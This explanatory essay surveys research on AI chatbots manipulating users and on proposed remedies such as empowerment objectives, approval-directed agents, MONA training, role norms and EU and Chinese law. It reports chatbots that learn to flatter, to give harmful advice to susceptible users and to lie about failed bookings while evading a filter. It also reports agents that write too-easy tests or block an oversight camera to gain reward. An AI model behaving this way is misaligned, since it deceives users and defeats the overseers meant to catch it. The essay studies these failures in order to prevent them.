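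This difference probably arises because people mark a chatbot down for harm they have noticed. The signs that someone had acted against their values often included expressions of regret, so that category partly selects for low ratings. A person whom the chatbot has helped to believe in a conspiracy typically still believes in it when rating the chatbot. Approval may therefore be a fair guide to disappointments that users can recognise, but a poor guide to false beliefs.

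Several things besides the replies could explain the high ratings. The users who rate conversations are not a random sample. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that pushed back. Suppose lonely users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time whatever the chatbot writes, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. If lonely users also ask more often for verdicts on their relationships, those conversations will have higher ratings even if nobody likes the verdicts. The language models that classified the conversations also make mistakes. Their severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Finally, some people knowingly want to delegate a decision, and their approval may be sincere and sensible.

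The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, particularly from about June. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the mix of users who rate conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

They also tested directly whether a preference model favours replies that disempower the user. They took 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into giving such replies and had Claude write 32 replies to each. A preference model of the kind used to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless then picked the best. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks would have risen as it chose from more replies, but it barely changed. Anthropic's preference model thus seems neither to favour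 such replies, as users do, nor to discourage them. A company that trained on raw thumbs-up data might get a worse result, as OpenAI apparently did.

### Flattery without a plan

A sceptic could accept these findings but deny that they have much to do with manipulation. People write agreeable things to each other, and a language model trained on their writing will produce agreeable text. If raters reward that text, training makes it more common. On this view, a sycophantic chatbot is like a recommender that predicts only the next click: it gives people what they like, and any effect on their beliefs is a by-product.

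Imitation of human writing cannot explain all of this behaviour. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned from human writing when Williams and colleagues began training it, but it praised pharmacists' plans to steal medication only after a few rounds of rewards from simulated users. Imitation better explains its political agreement with users, much of which was present before that training. The researchers note that it remains unclear how much of deployed chatbots' sycophancy comes from the training text and how much from the ratings.

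It is harder to tell whether the chatbot learned to respond to people's tastes or learned a strategy for changing their minds. A simple association would be enough to produce its treatment of susceptible users, because training rewarded encouragement when the profile described someone gullible and sound advice when it didn't. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender showed users articles they disliked, accepting low ratings at first in return for higher ones later. The chatbot could not have learned to do this from conversations with only one rated reply.

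The booking conversations provide stronger evidence of influence on beliefs. Users rate the chatbot well when they think they have a ticket, but not when they know about the error, so the lie seems to be rewarded because users believe it. Training a second chatbot with users who can see the error message would test this directly. The second chatbot should learn to admit the error if this explanation is right, but should still claim success if the first lies only because raters like cheerful text.

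When the filter blocked the lie, the chatbot learned another way to avoid an unhappy user. This happened over many rounds of training, which selected replies that escaped the filter and still pleased users. Carroll and colleagues proposed this kind of adaptation as a sign of something like planning, but training can produce it without any plan in the chatbot. To find a plan, researchers would have to look for such adaptation within a single conversation.

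Williams and colleagues also let the therapy chatbot write private notes before replying, to see how it reasoned. The notes nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. They may not be reliable evidence of intent, even though they read that way, because the researchers had not used such notes in training and other work has shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning, because the chatbot found a justification for whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the user's situation.

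The evidence from chatbots in public use supports the sceptic more than the laboratory evidence does. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users typically asked for validation, got it, and asked for more. The GPT-4o episode can also be explained without a plan to manipulate users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings are what we would expect if chatbots had learned that people like agreement. But the booking conversations show that training can produce a chatbot that deceives people without any plan to do so, and a traveller left without a ticket is harmed whether or not anyone intended to mislead him.

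The distinction matters more for remedies. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and both Cheng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues recommend looking beyond how users feel at the time. This should help against false good news, since a traveller wrongly told that he has a ticket will find out at the airport. It should also help if the problem is only that users enjoy flattery they later regret. But a chatbot scored on whether users are still satisfied in six months has more time to change what satisfies them, and could score higher by making them more dependent on it or easier to please.

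## Other goals than satisfaction, and rules on the means

Some researchers propose giving agents a goal other than satisfaction, such as widening people's options or acting in ways an overseer approves of. Others propose restricting the means agents may use, through training methods, professional norms or law. Each proposal would prevent some forms of manipulation but not others.

### Counting a person's options

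Empowerment is a measure of how many different outcomes a person is able to bring about. In its usual form, which goes back to work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, it is

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is what the person does and S′ is the state of the world some time later. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much her choice of action determines what happens. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

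Suppose a patient in a wheelchair can reliably get to any of four rooms. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If physiotherapy lets her reach eight rooms, it rises to 3 bits. If her care assistant wheels her into the garden whatever she does, it is zero, even if she loves the garden. Talking her out of wanting to walk, or coaxing a high rating out of her, leaves her empowerment at 2 bits, so an assistant that maximises it gains nothing from either.

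Jacob Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI system that empowers people doesn't need a detailed model of their values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth and health, so an agent can help people in the long run without learning their goals. He adds that a selfish machine would need a workable estimate of its own empowerment anyway, and that designers could apply the same kind of estimate to people.

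Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a simple grid world learned to open a door for a "leader" and then get out of the way, without any information about the leader's goal. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant instead blocked the leader from entering a tunnel that had the leader's reward at the end, because the leader would have had few options inside.

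Cannell accepts that an empowering agent would sometimes change people's minds. It might talk them into choices that increase their future power, and if their minds eventually became the main limit on what they could do, it would try to alter their minds too. He expects such changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest. Byrnes objected in a comment on the post that he didn't see how a formula for empowerment could distinguish giving someone resources from brainwashing him to seek them. In his example, it is good if an AI system spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday. But if it spends Monday brainwashing him to be hungrier for power, he will also have more resources from Tuesday onwards. Cannell replied that a system more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself than to turn someone into a better earner.

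This reply compares two ways of making a person richer, but an agent can use both. If an assistant earns a man 100 a day and he gives 60 to his children, persuading him to give them only 10 leaves him 50 a day richer, however good the assistant is at earning. Cannell also suggests that the agent rely on what it has learned of people's values in the short term and on empowerment in the long term. This addresses the problem more directly, but the agent would then have to infer what people want, which his proposal was meant to avoid.

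### Empowerment in practice

Computing the maximum over everything a person could do is impractical except in the simplest worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "effective" empowerment, the mutual information between what the person actually tends to do and what happens later. The assistant learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's current action. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the action mattered, and the assistant is rewarded for making that difference large.

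They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a simulated human prepares dishes and the assistant moves ingredients and plates. The simulated human had learned to play by imitation. The table compares the method's average scores with those of an assistant that infers the human's reward, an earlier empowerment method called AvE, and an assistant that acts at random.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
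|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | **72.0** | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | **8.4** | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | **91.3** | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead because this gave her action more effect. The comparison with rival methods was weak because neither clearly beat random movement in any kitchen, and Myers and colleagues ran no tests with real people.

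They also proved a link between empowerment and reward. Suppose that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, that every state is reachable, and that she pursues her goals more or less rationally. Then, over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how rational she is and e is about 2.718. High empowerment thus guarantees some success on average over all the goals she might have had. It guarantees nothing about the goal she does have.

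The switch to effective empowerment also means that the assistant can again raise its score by changing what the person wants, though the paper doesn't draw this consequence. If the patient goes to the garden 90% of the time and spreads her other trips evenly over the remaining three rooms, her actions carry only about 0.63 bits of information about where she ends up. If she went to all four rooms equally often, they would carry 2 bits. An assistant that could make her restless enough to do so would more than triple its score without opening any doors for her.

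Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, return to what a person could do and add what she knows and expects. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ,

where g runs over a wide range of goals that she might have, and V(g) is the probability that she would achieve g if she tried. If ζ is above 1, reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

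The agent has no beliefs about her actual goal, so it can't raise W by giving her an easier one. It can raise W by informing her, because V(g) depends on what she knows. For example, a ramp adds nothing to her power until she knows it exists. The model also assumes that she plans for the worst action the agent hasn't publicly ruled out. This assumption isn't meant to be realistic, but it gives the agent a reason to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly and responding to certain commands in a fixed way.

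To serve several people, the agent adds up −2^(−W) over all of them. Reducing one person's W from 1 bit to 0 lowers the sum by 0.5. Raising someone else's W from 1 bit, by however much, adds less than 0.5, so the agent can't justify taking one person's last choice by giving more power to another.

However, Heitzig and Potham also want the agent to improve human thinking. Their formula gives it a reason to bring people into states in which they choose more rationally and can reach more of their possible goals. Helping the patient sleep well or explaining something clearly would count, but weakening a habit she is fond of could count too. The agent also values her knowledge for what it helps her achieve, so a useful falsehood might score as well as the truth. Heitzig and Potham conclude only that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility.

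### Options that do no good, and options taken from others

More options don't always make a life better. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then can't travel as freely. An assistant that maximised their options would have a reason to stop them having the child, perhaps by making parenthood sound worse than it is. The same applies to marriage, a demanding career or a religious vow, since any serious commitment rules out some options. An agent that maximises people's options instead of their satisfaction may therefore still manipulate them, to keep them uncommitted.

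An assistant may also harm people it isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goals and helped with those. The researchers measured whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random, using 100 generated layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

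| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses control: empowerment goal | Bystander loses control: inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss of control, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost control but not how much. The assistants caused these losses in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another could have freed a bystander who began trapped in a corner, but never did, because the user had no use for that corner.

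The objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move randomly when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze her. Empowerment was the safer goal in this respect, and giving the empowering assistant more abilities didn't steadily make it worse.

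The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the joint version increased her empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each can do.

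### Can anyone define manipulation?

Byrnes raises a more basic doubt in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He argues that people's ordinary ideas of empowerment and manipulation rest on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's deepest wants have no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If we can't trace the act to anyone else, we credit it to Ahmed.

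Every want has causes, including upbringing, hormones and what other people have said. A machine that understood people very well would see these causes and could predict the effects of changing them. Byrnes thinks the difference between empowering someone and steering them would make less and less sense to such a machine, just as it makes no sense to talk about letting a pile of rocks fulfil itself.

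He goes through the alternatives that other researchers have suggested and finds that none gives him what he needs:

- Designers could penalise any difference between what a person comes to want and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, who suggested this as a stopgap, admits that it discourages good advice as well as manipulation.
- They could compare the person's wants with what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this worth considering, but doesn't know how to train a machine to aim at something so abstract.
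- They could define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, who then pursued them with great ingenuity, would still pass this test.
- They could build an AI that informs people without caring what they end up believing. Byrnes thinks that such an AI would explain things badly, because explaining a difficult idea involves noticing where the listener is confused and trying to put it right.

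A commenter replied that some workable concept must exist. A general problem-solver hands parts of a problem to other processes, and it would get nothing done if each process tried to take over the rest. It must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other. Byrnes answered that human minds don't divide up so neatly. We keep the rest of a plan in mind while we work on one part of it.

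Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation that would still work against a machine much cleverer than its designers. Judges, nurses and parents manage with a rougher one, and they can argue over hard cases. His argument is strongest against making empowerment the sole goal of a very powerful agent, and much weaker against using empowerment to check whether a care robot hinders people.

### Asking whether an overseer would approve

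An agent can also choose each action based on whether an overseer would approve of it now. In *Approval directed agents*, an early statement of the idea, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly if the overseer thought about them carefully. Since the ratings are hypothetical, the imagined overseer could have powerful computers, many assistants and a great deal of time.

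Byrnes explains the attraction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), building on an analysis by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. An agent that wants a good verdict on the results of an act a maximises the expected value of

H_later(results of a),

where H_later is the overseer's judgement afterwards. It can raise this number by deceiving or brainwashing the overseer. An approval-directed agent maximises

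H_now(a)

instead. The overseer as he is now would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash him, so the agent doesn't choose it. Hibbard protected his machine's estimate in a similar way, by scoring plans with its present judgement, and here the same move protects the person. If the patient heard today about a month-long campaign to make her give up walking, she would presumably object, however content she might be at the end of it.

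Christiano's list of extra resources also includes the benefit of hindsight. This would help Hugh catch acts that turned out badly, but if a real overseer judges an act afterwards, the act may already have influenced them.

Byrnes takes two practical problems with approval from Demski. First, a person considers several plans a second, and a useful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human can supply them, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which can be wrong. Second, the overseer can judge only what he understands. If the agent is inventing a new technology, an overseer who has never heard of the physics can't say whether the next experiment is a good idea. Approval stops the agent from gaining by manipulating the overseer's future judgement, but it somewhat limits what the agent can achieve, and the agent can still exploit flaws in its model of his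 present judgement.

### Approval Reward and the adoring fans

People may already work partly in this way. Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires a man, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, the drive that he thinks keeps most people from secretly drugging unhappy people.

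Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with ordinary reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. If an engineer presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, he expects the robot to learn to be noticed following rules. Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, so it can make a plan unpleasant before anyone else finds out about it. Language models show something similar because they imitate people, though researchers disagree about whether this will last as the models become more powerful. In machines that learn mainly by reward, Byrnes expects Approval Reward to be absent unless programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

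A powerful machine that wanted approval could also be very dangerous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's pessimist worries that such a machine, if it wanted human admiration, would brainwash people into adoring fans, then rebuild their brains so they could adore it more. The pessimist also suspects that human honesty depends on a fear of exposure. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A much more capable machine could invent lies that had no realistic chance of being discovered.

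The optimist replies that Approval Reward produces two kinds of motive. A wish for future admiration does give a reason to brainwash people, but pride in being a certain sort of person now does not. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, with no plan to brainwash that figure. The pessimist answers that pride needs contact with real people to remain a good guide, since people tend to start behaving strangely or badly in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for decades. He adds that engineers might be able to reduce a machine's need for such contact. Byrnes leaves the dispute open.

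The reply shows that wanting to be admirable differs from wanting admiration, but a machine with both motives might favour the second. Self-deception is another risk. Byrnes observes that people who become good at influencing others rarely think of themselves as manipulators, and call what they do inspiration or leadership. A machine that took pride in never manipulating anyone could likewise redescribe its manipulation as helpful advice.

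### Short horizons with foresight

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, turns approval into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed it in a paper of that name. Farquhar had earlier worked on path-specific objectives, which leave selected effects out of an agent's calculations. MONA changes which rewards can reinforce an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action a_t according to the reward that follows it over many steps,

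r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA strengthens it according to

r_t + A(a_t),

where A is an overseer's rating of how good the action looks for the future. The overseer looks ahead, but the agent never learns from what its action later brings about.

Suppose the care assistant sees the patient twice. If it encourages her to walk in the first session, it earns a rating of 5 and then 6 in the second. If it quietly discourages her from walking, it earns 4 and then 9, because she has become easier to please. Ordinary training that counts both sessions equally favours discouragement, by 13 to 11. MONA instead scores the first session's action by adding an overseer's rating of it to that session's rating. If the overseer gives encouragement 3 and discouragement 0, the scores are 5 + 3 = 8 and 4 + 0 = 4, so training favours encouragement.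 The overseer can also give credit in advance to treatments that take weeks to work.

In the paper's experiments, ordinary training taught agents to set up an undeserved reward in one step and collect it in a later one. One agent wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if it passed. The agent learned to write tests that were too easy. In a grid world, a robot that was supposed to deliver one box learned to block the camera that would have stopped it, then deliver more. Agents trained with MONA did neither, although they had no extra safeguard against using a trick once they found it.

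MONA doesn't stop an agent from using a trick that raises its reward immediately. If the assistant could get a 9 in the first session by pleading for it, and the overseer noticed nothing wrong and rated the act 0, pleading would score 9 and encouragement 8. An agent trained with MONA also can't discover a good long-term strategy by trial and error if the overseer sees no merit in the strategy's first steps, so developers may have to give up some performance. They would also have to avoid reintroducing the long-term incentive in another way. For example, if they trained many assistants with MONA and kept whichever had the most satisfied patients after six months, they would be selecting for long-run influence, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

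### Norms that go with a role

A good nurse tells patients the truth, asks before she treats them, and respects a refusal, even when doing otherwise would leave them more satisfied. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that AI systems should likewise follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. It also argues that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

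Their case for role norms begins with doubts about preferences as a target. People's preferences often fail to capture what they value. Some of their values can't be compared on a common scale, and people form many preferences only when asked to choose. A machine that maximises preference satisfaction therefore has a partly undefined target, which it can help to define. Norms for a role are public and can rule out a method of persuasion even if the patient would be very happy with the result. They also let people with different values agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on what makes a life go well.

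Norms restrict only the conduct they describe, and someone has to interpret them. Applying "Don't pressure patients", for example, requires judging when a reminder becomes pressure. If companies write the standards for their own products, there may be little real negotiation over them. Norms also change, and an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people can influence what those people come to regard as normal.

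### A developer's rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution instructs Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses". Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but they may not turn it against users' interests, for instance by having it create false urgency.

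Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to. The constitution also warns against encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest.

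These rules would forbid both the frightening evening talks with the patient and coaxing a rating out of her. They depend on training to make Claude follow them, and on Claude's estimate of what someone would endorse on reflection. Anthropic writes the rules and decides whether Claude has kept them. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied for distortions of reality took place in December 2025, the month before the new text was published, so they can't show whether it has made Claude less sycophantic.

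### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To apply it, a regulator must establish that the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The regulator must also establish that this leads the person to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely.

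Because an effect is enough, a regulator need not show that anyone intended to distort people's behaviour. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training. On this broad reading, the word "purposefully" does not necessarily exempt a chatbot that learned from people's ratings to manipulate them. The Act's recitals exempt lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, if it meets the relevant standards, such as explicit consent.

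The rest could be difficult to prove. The patient whose assistant frightened her out of physiotherapy lost a 60% chance of walking, which is surely significant. A regulator would still have to show that she would otherwise have accepted the treatment, and she might now testify that she is glad she didn't. Flattery that makes thousands of people slightly more stubborn in their quarrels may not harm any of them significantly. The recitals do mention that harm can build up over time, which helps in cases of gradual influence.

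The ban has applied since February 2025 and the fines for breaking it since August 2025. National market surveillance authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a case like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where a chatbot misled only the users it could identify as susceptible, the authorities would need access to those users' conversations.

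China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, apply specifically to systems that simulate a personality and keep people company. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would bar providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It would also bar them from making "controlling users' psychology" or encouraging dependence a design goal. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave a conversation. Larger services would need security assessments, and regulators could order providers that failed to correct violations to suspend their services.

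A regulator can check for a two-hour reminder without proving anything about a user's state of mind. The clause on design goals also covers the objective itself, whereas the European ban applies only once distorted behaviour has caused significant harm or is likely to. But a provider can honestly deny that it designed a chatbot to make people dependent if it only rewarded the chatbot for their approval and the chatbot learned to make them dependent as a result.
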